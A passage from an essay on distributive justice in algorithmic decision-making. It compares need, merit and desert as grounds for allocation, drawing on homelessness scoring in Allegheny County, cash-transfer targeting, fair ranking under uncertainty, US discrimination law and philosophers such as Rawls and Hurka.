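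The priority view also takes the size of the benefit into account, so it doesn't always favour the worst-off person. Suppose we measure how well off people are by their chance of avoiding homelessness, and help would raise X's chance from 0.1 to 0.2 and Y's from 0.5 to 0.9. If the moral value of a person's position is the square root of that chance, helping X adds 0.13 and helping Y adds 0.24, so Y should get the place. If it is the natural logarithm, which gives more weight to people near the bottom, helping X adds 0.69 and helping Y adds 0.59, so X should get it. Both functions are versions of the priority view, and the view alone doesn't determine which to use.

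A chance may also be the wrong thing to weight. If X and Y would be equally badly off on the street, preventing homelessness is worth as much for Y as for X, and the programme is four times as likely to prevent it for Y. X would then have priority only if X had some other disadvantage, such as worse health.

A third reading measures need by how much a person would benefit from the help on offer. This favours Y. Suppose the city has 100 places for 100 people like X and 100 like Y. If it gives all the places to people like X, it can expect 80 people like X and 50 like Y to become homeless, or 130 in total. If it gives them all to people like Y, it can expect 90 people like X and 10 like Y to become homeless, or 100 in total.

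| Reading of need | Justifying attribute (J) | Who gets the place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold at 0.7 | Risk without help is above 0.7 | X |
| Threshold at 0.4 | Risk without help is above 0.4 | Undecided |
| Severity | Risk without help | X |
| Priority | Position without help and gain from it, weighted | Depends on the weights |
| Capacity to benefit | Fall in risk due to help | Y |

Some would say that capacity to benefit isn't a kind of need. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) lists need and efficiency as separate principles of justice, alongside equality and desert, and preventing the most homelessness per place looks like efficiency. But Wiggins's account gives some support to counting capacity to benefit as need. On his account, a person needs a particular thing only if going without it would harm them, and going without this programme raises X's risk by just 0.1.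 X needs a home more than Y does, but Y needs this programme more. If that is right, the city should look for something that would help X more, as well as debating who gets the place.

### Are the worst-off the people who gain most?

If the people in the worst position also gained the most from help, choosing by severity and choosing by capacity to benefit would select the same people. Evidence that a programme works on average can't show whether the worst-off gain the most. *Serving Highest Needs* (Klingmann and Gross, 2026) cites research finding that temporary financial assistance targeted to households at risk reduces entries into homelessness. To choose between X and Y, a city would have to know how much the assistance reduces each person's risk.

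*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied this question using a cash transfer programme in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, or three quarters of a year's average household spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The experiment covered 653 villages, and the analysis used 4,749 eligible households. Haushofer and colleagues trained a machine learning model on 16 facts about each household, such as its size and major assets. The model predicted each household's consumption per person without the transfer and how much the transfer would increase household consumption.

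They then compared the half of households predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most. The two halves overlap, but on average the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person, and the half predicted to gain most gained 64% more.

They weighed the two considerations using a welfare function in which extra consumption matters more for people who have less, a mathematical form of the priority view. The strength of the priority can be expressed as the value someone would place on a 50–50 chance of $0 or $100. Someone with no extra concern for the badly off would value it at $50, and a lower value means a stronger priority. Judged by consumption, giving the money to the most deprived half was the better of the two policies only if the value was below about $36. A laboratory study in Nairobi found average risk aversion equivalent to a value of about $49. In the published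 version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

This is persuasive to the extent that attitudes to gambling are a good guide to justice. People who take risks with their own money may still think the very poor have much stronger claims than the fairly poor. They could accept all the measurements and still set the weight higher.

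The study also shows that widows' households and those with few working-age adults would lose out if a charity chose recipients only by how much they would gain, because these households gained less. Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households were better off per person and gained more in total. Haushofer and colleagues warn that favouring people who can make the most of a transfer may deepen existing inequalities. They suggest that the poorest households may need longer support or a different kind of help.

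The conflict was weaker for food. On an index of food security, which includes how often people skipped meals, the most deprived half gained as much as the half that gained most. But total household spending on food rose about twice as much in the half that gained most. The two results differ partly because the index behaves like a per-person measure while spending is totalled by household, and each household got the same sum however many people it had to feed.

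In another experiment, the people who seemed to need help most gained unusually little from it. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed trials with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. The university texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%.

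Athey and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if only half of the students had received reminders. Choosing the half least likely to file would have raised the filing rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%, a smaller increase than choosing students at random. Choosing the half for whom reminders had the highest predicted effect would have raised it to 41.2%. The best policy they found gave priority to students with a middling chance of filing. Reminders seem to work on students who are already close to filing, and had less effect on students who had left college.

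Some of the students least likely to file may have needed help, such as someone to sit down with them and fill in the form. Others had dropped out and perhaps had no use for next year's aid. A low chance of filing doesn't distinguish between these groups, and it is a poor indication of who needs a text message.

### Finding the worst-off

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask whether an agency trying to help the worst-off should spend its money on better predictions of who they are or on assessing more people. They used records of 274,515 German jobseekers to predict how long each would stay unemployed. They trained the model on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015.

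The model explained only 15% of the variation in how long people were unemployed (an R² of 0.15), which is typical of predictions about people's lives. About 15% of the unemployment spells lasted more than a year, Germany's legal definition of long-term unemployment. In a group of 1,000 jobseekers, that would be 150 people. If the agency assessed the 100 jobseekers with the worst predicted outcomes, it would reach 42 of the 150 (28%). Assessing 250 would reach 84 (56%). To reach three quarters, it would have to assess about 400.

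Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two ways of spending money with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = (extra share of the worst-off found by assessing more people) / (extra share found by predicting better).

The ratio compares the gain from assessing more people with the gain from an equally large improvement in prediction, such as one percentage point more of the population assessed and one percentage point more of the variation explained. If the ratio is 3, the agency should expand assessment as long as this costs less than three times as much as improving prediction. In a simplified mathematical model, the ratio was at least 1 when predictions explained between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency could assess no more people than it was looking for. Better prediction helped more mainly when the existing predictions were almost useless or almost perfect. In the German data,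 a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the worst-off people than the complex model.

These results assume that assessing someone who turns out not to be at risk does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview but not for the last bed in a shelter. The study also measures only whether the agency finds people at risk, not whether its support would get them back to work sooner.

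### A homelessness tool in 2026

Local homelessness services in the United States must use an assessment tool to qualify for federal funding, as Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its own tool since 2020. In *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), the county's Department of Human Services estimates that about 800 housing units became available in 2019, when it assessed more than 2,000 eligible households.

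The tool gives each household a score from 1 to 10. It uses county records to predict four events in the next year if the person stays unhoused: a mental health inpatient stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and further homelessness. Staff use the score to rank households, but a coordinator makes the final decision.

Until an update in 2025, the score didn't include homelessness itself. In a methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the department compares the two versions. Homelessness now makes up half of the score, and the other three events make up a sixth each. When a random person who became homeless again is compared with a random person who didn't, the old version gave the first person the higher score 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and the new version does so 68% of the time. Of the people who scored 8 to 10 on the new version, 56%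 became homeless again within a year, compared with 41% of those who scored 8 to 10 on the old one.

If the county houses the people at highest risk and they do well, a model trained on their records may rate similar people as low risk. To avoid this, the department trained the model only on people who didn't get housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled the people who did. The score estimates what will happen to people without housing, so it measures severity.

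The department argues that the score also captures capacity to benefit. It cites evidence that its housing programmes "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness, and infers that the people at highest risk are the most likely to benefit. The inference is valid if the evidence holds for everyone. If housing reduced both X's risk and Y's to zero, X would gain 0.9 and Y 0.5, and there would be no conflict between severity and benefit. If housing works less well for people with the most serious problems, the conflict returns. The evidence is also only about homelessness, so the department needs separate evidence for the half of the score that predicts jail and hospital use.

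The update moved priority from women to men. Women's share of single people with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of the families most likely to get housing fell from 83% to 71%. The department attributes this to men's higher risk of homelessness over the next year, 38% compared with 26% for women. It concludes that the update doesn't substantially shift resources, but its figures for race support this better than its figures for gender. If need is the probability of being homeless, the shift corrects an earlier error. But the score treats every return to homelessness as equally bad. If a year on the street is more dangerous for women, they could have greater need despite their lower probability of being homeless. The score doesn't predict domestic violence, though the county reserves some housing for victims of it.

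### Objections to need

Critics object that if an agency always helps the worst-off first, a few people could use up all its resources. Some patients will remain the worst-off however much a hospital spends on them, so a hospital following this rule would never get to anyone else. Giving priority to everyone below a threshold doesn't solve the problem, because some people can't reach the threshold at any cost.

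The objection is decisive against that rule, but the other readings of need can limit what one person may claim. Suppose intensive support would cut X's risk of homelessness from 0.9 to 0.3 but costs as much as five ordinary places. Those places would cut the risk for five people like Y by 0.4 each, or 2.0 in total, compared with 0.6 for X. On the priority view, X should get the support only if a given reduction in her risk counts for more than about 3.3 times as much as the same reduction in theirs. If further spending would do nothing for her, she doesn't need it in Wiggins's sense, although she is still in need. Because the people who would go without also have needs, need alone can justify a limit. The weights are still hard to choose, and some people in a terrible position will get less than they could use.

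Allocating by need also ignores how the need arose. Allegheny's tool gives people a higher score if they are likely to end up in jail, so conduct that would count against them on some views of desert improves their chances of housing. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent harm, and the county describes the four events as indicators of harm. Someone who objects to helping people with self-inflicted needs is appealing to responsibility. The objection to ignoring the cause is stronger when somebody else caused the need. If a tenant's flat burned down because the landlord was negligent, the tenant has a complaint against the landlord that a new flat doesn't settle. This is a reason to make the landlord pay, but it needn't affect who gets the next available flat.

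People may also exaggerate their needs to get help. The questionnaire that Allegheny County used before 2020 relied on applicants' own answers to questions such as whether they had tried to harm themselves or anyone else in the past year, and whether drinking or drug use would make it hard for them to stay housed (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2020). An applicant who knows how the scoring works has a reason to say yes. The county worried more that applicants would understate their needs, since people in a crisis may forget things or be unwilling to share stigmatising information with a stranger.

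Using official records removes most of the opportunity to exaggerate, but it creates other errors. About 5% of applicants have too little history in the county's records to get a score, so they answer a shorter questionnaire instead. A person who avoids hospitals may have a long record and still look healthier than they are. In consultations, people also worried that the records might be wrong or incomplete. Staff can discuss a case and change its priority if the score doesn't fit what the applicant has told them. This lets applicants correct errors in the records, but it also gives them some room to exaggerate.

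### When need suits a decision

Need is a suitable ground for allocating a benefit when people have a claim to it because they lack something it would provide. Emergency treatment, food and shelter are clear examples. Need is not a suitable ground for choosing a surgeon, even if an applicant badly needs the salary, because patients depend on the surgeon's skill. Organ allocation and jobseeker programmes are less clear cases because these decisions usually also depend heavily on how well the help will work.

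Some mistakes in measuring need are visible in what a system predicts. Predictions of people's costs or use of a service can miss those who need the service but go without it, as when a health system uses past spending to measure illness. Another warning sign is a ranking that would stay the same whatever help the agency offered. The students who most need a reminder are probably not the ones who most need a tutor, so a single risk score is unlikely to identify both groups.

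The score needed to get a place also depends on how many places there are, so people below it may still be in need. In Allegheny, the people most likely to get housing are families who score 7 or more and single people who score 10, because families and single people have separate units. A single person who scores 9 may well be in serious need and still miss out.

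## Merit as the ground

Merit, not need, is the obvious ground for choosing a surgeon. J then measures how well each applicant would fit the position, and better-qualified applicants have a stronger claim to it.

### Merit depends on the purpose

A person has merit only in some context. If people are discussing the greatest baseball players and someone asks whether Einstein was meritorious, the right answer is no, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Meritocracy* (2023) points out. Aristotle thought the best flutes should go to the best flute players, and that noble birth gave nobody a claim to them.

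Suppose a university has one vacancy and two applicants. Dana scores 9 out of 10 for research and 4 for teaching, while Eli scores 6 and 8. If the post is mainly for research and the university gives research 80% of the weight, Dana's total is 8.0 and Eli's is 6.4. If the post is mainly for teaching and the university reverses the weights, Dana's total is 5.0 and Eli's is 7.6. Likewise, a medical school that wants to train researchers has reason to rank its applicants differently from one that wants to supply rural areas with doctors. Someone has to choose the purpose, on grounds other than merit, before a system can rank anyone by merit.

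Merit also differs from the results it usually produces. In the encyclopedia's example, Daryl and John apply to a widget factory. Daryl is faster, more skilled and more careful, but many of the factory's workers are racist, so he would make fewer widgets per hour there than John. Daryl still has more merit. A hiring model trained on the factory's output records could accurately predict this difference in output and recommend John. If the factory used output per hour as J, it would treat the effect of its workers' prejudice as a shortcoming of Daryl's.

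In other cases it is harder to tell merit from other people's reactions. Customers may buy more from a saleswoman because she is personable or because they prefer her race, and only the first is a merit. Many women prefer a female gynaecologist, and philosophers have no agreed test for whether being a woman is then a merit. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once wrote that black skin would count as merit if it helped a doctor do a particular medical job better. He later withdrew this and compared skin colour to height, which may help someone contribute to a university's basketball team without being a merit.

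### Arguments for selecting by merit

One argument for assigning jobs by merit is that everyone gains when capable people hold important jobs. In *Merit and Meritocracy* (1978), Norman Daniels concluded that efficiency requires whichever assignment of people to jobs is most productive overall. That may not give each job to its best applicant. Suppose Jill would produce 10 units a day in the first job and 9 in the second, and Jack would produce 8 and 3. Putting Jill in the first job and Jack in the second yields 10 + 3 = 13 units, but swapping them yields 9 + 8 = 17. The efficient choice is therefore to give Jack the first job, even if Jill wants it and would do it better.

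*On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (2021) studies a related problem, in which a person's performance depends on who else the organisation selects. A football club with four good strikers may gain more from a mediocre goalkeeper than from a fifth good striker. Scoring applicants one at a time does not account for this.

People besides the applicants also have a stake in who gets the job. The philosopher Alan Goldman argued that society has a right to the benefits of competent work, and that this is part of why the best applicant deserves the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meritocracy* explains that arguments like his often assume the selector has a duty to third parties. If a hospital hires the director's incompetent nephew, both its patients and the rejected applicants have a complaint.

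George Sher argues that selecting by merit respects the applicants themselves. An employer who does so ignores everything about them except their ability to do the work, and so treats them as agents whose actions can make a difference. Much automated hiring would fail this test. For example, an employer might reject people who applied late at night because a model predicts that they will leave sooner. Even if such applicants do tend to leave sooner, the employer is ignoring how well they can do the job.

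The philosopher Thomas Mulligan holds that people deserve positions on their merits, provided they have had equal opportunities to develop them. The encyclopedia illustrates this kind of view with a race in which blonde runners get a ten-second head start. A blonde runner who narrowly beats a brunette is entitled to the medal under the rules, but the brunette ran faster and deserves it. Mulligan cites experiments suggesting that people in many cultures, including young children, find it fair to reward merit. A review of his book *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that people agree only on the vague idea that everyone should get their due, and disagree about how much a chief executive or a pop star should get. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for any particular choice of J.

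David Miller thinks rewards should be proportional to what people contribute, and that hiring the best-qualified applicant is the policy most likely to achieve this. That applicant may not have contributed anything yet, so their merit gives them a claim to the chance to earn a reward rather than to a reward for past work.

If output is all that matters, the factory should hire John. Sher's and Mulligan's arguments support hiring Daryl instead, because his co-workers' racism is not part of his ability. An organisation that uses predicted performance as J should therefore know which argument it is relying on.

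### Objections to meritocracy

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young attacked what she called the myth of merit in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She argued that merit could justify giving some people better jobs only if employers could measure competence by standards that were neutral between values and cultures. Most skilled jobs are too complex to measure this way. Evaluators instead assess qualities such as leadership or judgement, and their idea of these qualities tends to reflect the people who already hold the top positions.

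Defenders of merit can accept much of this and call for better measurement. Orchestras hold auditions behind screens so that juries can judge only the playing. A preference for a group that selectors unconsciously underrate may, like Fishkin's bonus points, cancel an error, so even affirmative action can be compatible with merit. Neither remedy answers Young's deeper point, because an orchestra that uses a screen must still decide what kind of playing to value. The university that gave research 80% of the weight was also making a value judgement. Young wanted people to decide on qualifications democratically. That seems compatible with selecting by merit, provided its defenders stop claiming that the standards are neutral and instead argue for them openly.

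Rawls's view that nobody deserves their talents or upbringing is a serious problem for Mulligan's argument. Mulligan can reply that equal opportunity would remove the advantages of a rich family, and a meritocrat could also try to offset differences in natural talent. But the objection is much weaker against the other arguments, because patients need a skilled surgeon even if the surgeon's steady hands were luck.

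Michael Sandel objects in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that when people believe success reflects merit, the successful become arrogant and the unsuccessful feel humiliated. He also blames meritocracy for employers' obsession with degrees from elite universities. Mulligan also dislikes this obsession but considers it a departure from merit. He argues that a Harvard education isn't much better than one from the University of Massachusetts but leads to far higher pay, so employers who insist on Harvard often pass over better candidates.

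Mulligan's reply answers the objection about degrees but not the one about humiliation. People who failed in a perfect meritocracy could not blame poverty or discrimination, as people in an unjust society can. It would take evidence to know how badly this would hurt them, and a moral judgment to decide whether that harm outweighs the benefit of having competent surgeons.

Sandel suggests that elite universities should set a standard and hold a lottery among the applicants who meet it. *Justice in Hiring* (Carey 2024) argues that justice often requires the same approach for jobs, because all sufficiently qualified applicants have an equal claim to meaningful work. Merit then determines who enters the lottery but not who wins it. This approach is most plausible where extra skill above the standard makes little difference. Patients would have reason to object if a hospital used a lottery to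 choose between an adequate surgeon and an outstanding one.

### When nobody knows who is better

Rawls also doubted that anyone could keep track of people's merits in enough detail to distribute goods by them. Predictive models use far more data than he had in mind, but they still leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a model gives applicant A a 0.6 probability of being better than applicant B. An employer who wants the best person will choose A. If every employer uses the same model, B will never get a job, even though B has a 0.4 probability of being the better candidate each time.

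Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that this is unfair. They propose the axiom that if A has at least as much merit as B with probability ρ, a fair policy should treat A at least as well as B with at least that probability. In the example, A should get the job with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. To rank more than two people, a system can randomly draw a level of merit for each person from the range that the evidence supports, rank everyone by these draws, and draw again for the next ranking. Each person's chance of taking a position then equals the probability that they belong there.

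An employer may find that too costly, so Singh and colleagues also define a weaker requirement. A policy is φ-fair if, for every person x and every k,

P(x is placed in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x belongs in the top k).

The requirement applies in full when φ is 1 and places no limit on the employer when φ is 0. When φ is 0.5, B must have at least a 20% chance of the job, so the employer may choose A up to 80% of the time.

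Suppose 100 vacancies each have one applicant like A and one like B. The applicant like A is the better candidate for 60 of them, and the applicant like B for the other 40.

| Rule | Better candidate hired | When A is better, A hired | When B is better, B hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always choose A | 60 of 100 | 60 of 60 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| 60–40 lottery | 52 of 100 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
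| Coin flip | 50 of 100 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The 60–40 lottery passes over the better candidate 48 times instead of 40, but it divides these mistakes between the two kinds of applicant. If the two kinds belong to different social groups and J is being the better candidate, the lottery also doesn't satisfy fair equality of chances. The better candidate's chance is 60% in one group and 40% in the other. Of the three rules, only the coin flip equalises those chances, and it ignores the evidence.

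Singh and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they ranked films. They took each film's average rating as its merit, used a tenth of the available ratings as evidence, and ranked random sets of 40 films. Full fairness lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% in the most extreme settings they tried. They attribute the small drop to uncertainty, which also limits how good the ordinary ranking can be. They also ran a paper recommender at a 2020 data science conference and gave half of its users fairer rankings. They concluded from both experiments that the loss to users was small.

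Full fairness can also greatly reduce the merit of the candidates recommended. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a job portal has one majority candidate with a known merit of 1. Suppose it also has 20 minority candidates, one with a merit of 1.1 and the rest with none, and it isn't known which one is better. An ordinary portal recommends the majority candidate, for a merit of 1. A fully fair portal never does, because that candidate is certainly not the best. It gives each minority candidate a 1 in 20 chance, for an average merit of 1.1 ÷ 20 = 0.055. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it gives the portal a strong incentive to find out which minority candidate is good. Until it does, employers will be sent someone who can't do the job 19 times out of 20.

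This happens because the axiom depends only on who is better, not on how much better they are. Singh and colleagues discuss a funding agency choosing between a safe project and one with a 1% chance of a huge success. However large that success would be, a fully fair agency may choose the risky project at most 1% of the time. They reply that an agency that wants breakthroughs should define merit as the probability of achieving one. That is sensible advice, but the definition of merit then has to cover everything the organisation cares about.

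The case for randomising is also weaker for jobs than for films. A website ranks the same films thousands of times, so randomising can give each its share of the top positions. A particular job comes up once, and the loser of a fair lottery still goes without it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that outsiders can hardly check whether a single decision was really random. They still prefer a lottery to choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90, a choice they regard as arbitrary but easy to defend.

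The later paper *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) accounts for how much merit differs. Its algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the results. It guarantees each group a minimum number of selections and divides each group's selections among its members in proportion to merit. Suppose an employer knows for certain that two members of a group have merits of 10 and 9. Singh and colleagues' axiom would let the employer choose the first every time, because it calls for randomising only when merit is uncertain. Proportional treatment would still randomise, choosing the first 10 times out of 19.

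### Merits on different scales

Sometimes an organisation can rank people within each group but has no common scale for comparing them across groups. Suppose a research fund judges applicants by how often other researchers cite them. Biologists cite one another far more than mathematicians do, so a ranking by raw citations would favour biologists even if the mathematicians were equally good.

Kearns, Roth and Wu address this problem in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection* (2017) by comparing people's percentile ranks within their own populations. If 40 citations put a mathematician above 90% of mathematicians, and 150 put a biologist above 70% of biologists, the mathematician has the stronger claim. Singh and colleagues point out that this assumes the order within each population is known. The fund lacks a way to compare the two orders, and giving the biologist a chance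 in a lottery wouldn't supply one.

Roemer ranks people within types to remove the influence of circumstances on effort, while Kearns and colleagues use the same calculation because the raw numbers mean different things in different fields. Both need an assumption about how the groups compare. Kearns and colleagues assume that a mathematician at the 90th percentile is as good as a biologist at the 90th percentile. If only outstanding mathematicians apply while biologists of every standard do, ranking people among the applicants will underrate the mathematicians. To avoid this, the fund would have to compare applicants with everyone in their field, and it may lack the data.

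Percentiles are also unsuitable when results in the job itself can be measured on a common scale. Patients care how often a surgeon's operations succeed, and a surgeon who ranked first in a weak class may still have poor results.

### Merit as a legal justification

Discrimination law mostly recognises justifications that resemble merit. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a group such as women or a racial minority. The employer has a defence if the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For example, a strength test that excludes more women than men could be lawful when hiring firefighters but not accountants.

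In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", directing all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. In the department's view, employers need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. People who sue must show that the specific practice caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective alternative that would produce less inequality.

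This would make merit much easier to invoke. The department lists SAT scores and aptitude tests among the tools that employers may use if they relate generally to job performance. But *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The opinion is neither legislation nor a court ruling, and employees can still sue under Title VII and state law.

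Other agencies have followed the same course. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines on how employers can show that a selection procedure is job-related. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

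The Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Pupils qualify for an admissions lottery through standardised tests, but those at more affluent schools need higher scores. Parents say the county designed the policy to disadvantage Asian American pupils. Balingit (2026) explains in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that lower courts dismissed the lawsuit because these pupils were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates. The ruling could affect how courts treat evidence of unequal results in employment, although the case isn't about Title VII.

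European Union law has a similar defence, called objective justification. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Choosing competent staff is a legitimate aim, but so is workplace safety, so the defence covers more than merit. It is also stricter than the Justice Department's reading of US law, because an employer must show that a test is necessary as well as useful.

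## Desert as the ground

Predictive models can help an employer select by merit, because that requires judging how well each applicant would do the job. It is much less clear that they can help an employer reward desert, which usually depends on what people have already done.

### What a desert claim consists of

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses a claim about desert as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is the person, M is the treatment and B is the basis, the fact that makes the person deserve it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose essay "Justice and Personal Desert" (1963) shaped the modern discussion, collected many examples, including a student who deserves a high grade for a good paper, a researcher who deserves gratitude for perfecting a serum, and an injured worker who deserves compensation from a negligent employer. If desert is the ground for an automated decision,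 J is the basis, B.

Philosophers generally agree that the basis for desert must be a fact about the person, but this rules out very little. Suppose that hanging an innocent man would deter a wave of crimes. That is a fact about him, yet he does not deserve to die. One explanation is that people must be responsible for the basis of what they deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry discusses this condition and another, both of which philosophers dispute. The second is that a person must already have the basis when they begin to deserve something because of it.

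Desert also differs from entitlement, which depends on the rules in force. The blonde runner with the ten-second head start was entitled to the medal, although the brunette deserved it. Likewise, someone who meets a bank's published criteria may be entitled to a loan, even if those criteria have nothing to do with desert.

According to Kuppler and colleagues, the main argument for distributing by desert is that it respects people by treating them as responsible for what they do. They add that there are other ways to respect people, so the argument permits distributing by desert but does not require it.

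### Effort, contribution and sacrifice

Three people pick fruit for a cooperative, which has €1,200 to divide among them. Priya picked 60 crates in 20 hours and turned down €200 of other work to do it. Quentin picked 40 crates in 50 hours and turned down €100. Rosa picked 20 crates in 30 hours and turned down €300. Kuppler and colleagues list three bases that people often propose for dividing the gains from joint work: contribution, effort and sacrifice. Priya would get the largest share if the money were divided by contribution, Quentin if it were divided by effort, and Rosa if it were divided by sacrifice.

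| Basis | Priya | Quentin | Rosa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution (crates) | €600 | €400 | €200 |
| Effort (hours) | €240 | €600 | €360 |
| Sacrifice (earnings given up) | €400 | €200 | €600 |
| Contribution × total cost to the worker | €480 | €480 | €240 |

One reason to divide the money by contribution is that there would be none without the crates, but this rewards Priya for being fast. Effort seems more within a person's control, but paying by the hour also rewards being slow. Dividing the money by sacrifice takes account of what Rosa gave up to do the work, but she gave up the most because she had the best alternative, so this basis favours people with good options.

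Hurka (2014), in *Desert*, argues that the pay a person deserves depends on their effort multiplied by their contribution. He counts everything bad about the work for the worker as effort, including danger, unpleasantness and training. On this view, someone who works hard at counting blades of grass deserves no pay, because the work contributes nothing. Someone whose skin gives off a pleasant scent also deserves none, because this takes no effort. If the two factors were added instead, both people would deserve some pay.

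Hurka intends the formula for hourly wages, but the cooperative can apply it to the whole harvest, as in the last row of the table. If it counts an hour of picking as a cost of €10, the work cost Priya €400 and the other two €600 each. Multiplying each person's cost by their crates gives 24,000 for Priya, 24,000 for Quentin and 12,000 for Rosa. But if it counts an hour as €20, Quentin's figure is higher than Priya's. Someone still has to decide how bad an hour of picking is.

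### Absolute and comparative desert

Suppose the cooperative pays by the crate, so Priya deserves €600 and Quentin €400, but it can afford only €300 and €200. Both get less than they deserve in absolute terms, but nothing is wrong in comparative terms, because each gets half of what they deserve. If the cooperative then finds another €200 and gives it all to Quentin, he gets exactly what he deserves, but Priya can now also complain that she still gets only half of what she deserves while he gets all of it.

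Fair equality of chances covers only the comparative part of desert, and only between groups. If J is the number of crates, a payroll system that paid all pickers half of what they deserved would satisfy it.

Philosophers have tried to quantify the absolute part. Fred Feldman proposed adjusting the value of welfare for desert, to answer Rawls's objection that utilitarians care about the total amount of welfare and not about who gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ways of doing this. Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and has 100. Multiplying each person's welfare by what they deserve makes it better to give ten more units to Jones (a total of 2,200) than to Smith (2,100), although Jones already has five times what he deserves. A more plausible formula subtracts the difference between what each person has and what they deserve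 from their welfare. This makes it better to give the ten units to Smith (a total of 30) than to Jones (10).

In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan thinks that if someone deserves a good life, it is better that they get more than they deserve than that they fall short by the same amount, and the difference grows with how much they deserve. Suppose one person has 10 units more than he deserves and nobody can change that. Kagan thinks comparative desert then calls for giving a more deserving person too much as well, until both excesses are equally bad. If each extra unit is half as bad in her case, she should get 20 units more than she deserves.

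Hurka thinks that what people deserve to be paid is a purely comparative question. The same work earns far more in a rich economy than in a poor one, and he doesn't believe either wage is the deserved one. Punishment is different, because a court that executed every car thief would treat them all alike and still give them much more than they deserve.

### Does anyone deserve their talents?

Rawls argues that nobody deserves to have more natural talent than other people or a better start in society. Priya, for example, did not earn her quick hands. He also denies that people deserve credit for what they make of their talents, because the character needed to make an effort depends largely on a fortunate family and upbringing, for which nobody can claim credit. Talented people are also more likely to try hard, since their efforts are more likely to succeed, and he sees no way to correct for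 this. He therefore calls the idea of rewarding desert impracticable.

Rawls still allows people to claim what just institutions have promised them. If the cooperative's rules are fair and it promised €10 a crate, Priya has a right to her €600. But she can't argue that fast pickers deserve more and that the cooperative therefore had to adopt this rule. Scheffler (2003), in *Distributive Justice and Economic Desert*, adds that a theory can reject distribution by desert and still give weight to effort and contribution. Similarly, T. M. Scanlon thinks that claims to deserve economic benefits either fail or turn out to be claims of justice of some other kind.

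Robert Nozick objected that the basis of desert need not itself be deserved "all the way down". If Priya had to deserve her quick hands, she would also have to deserve whatever gave her quick hands, and so on without end, so nobody would ever deserve anything. Greenblum replies in *Distributive and Retributive Desert in Rawls* that Rawls never required this. Rawls claimed only that nobody deserves to be more talented than others, so differences in talent can't by themselves justify differences in reward.

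Read this way, the argument is harder to answer. Hurka points out that Priya's talent would have produced nothing if she had not chosen to use it, and concludes that she deserves a reward for her whole contribution. But Rosa also chose to pick fruit, and she worked longer. Their output differs mostly because of speed, which neither of them chose. Hurka's reply is a good reason to pay Priya for her work, but a much weaker reason to pay her three times as much as Rosa. This is a particular problem for him because he thinks economic desert is entirely comparative. He could deny that differences in pay must reflect only what people are responsible for. He notes that many people deny this, but doesn't try to settle the matter.

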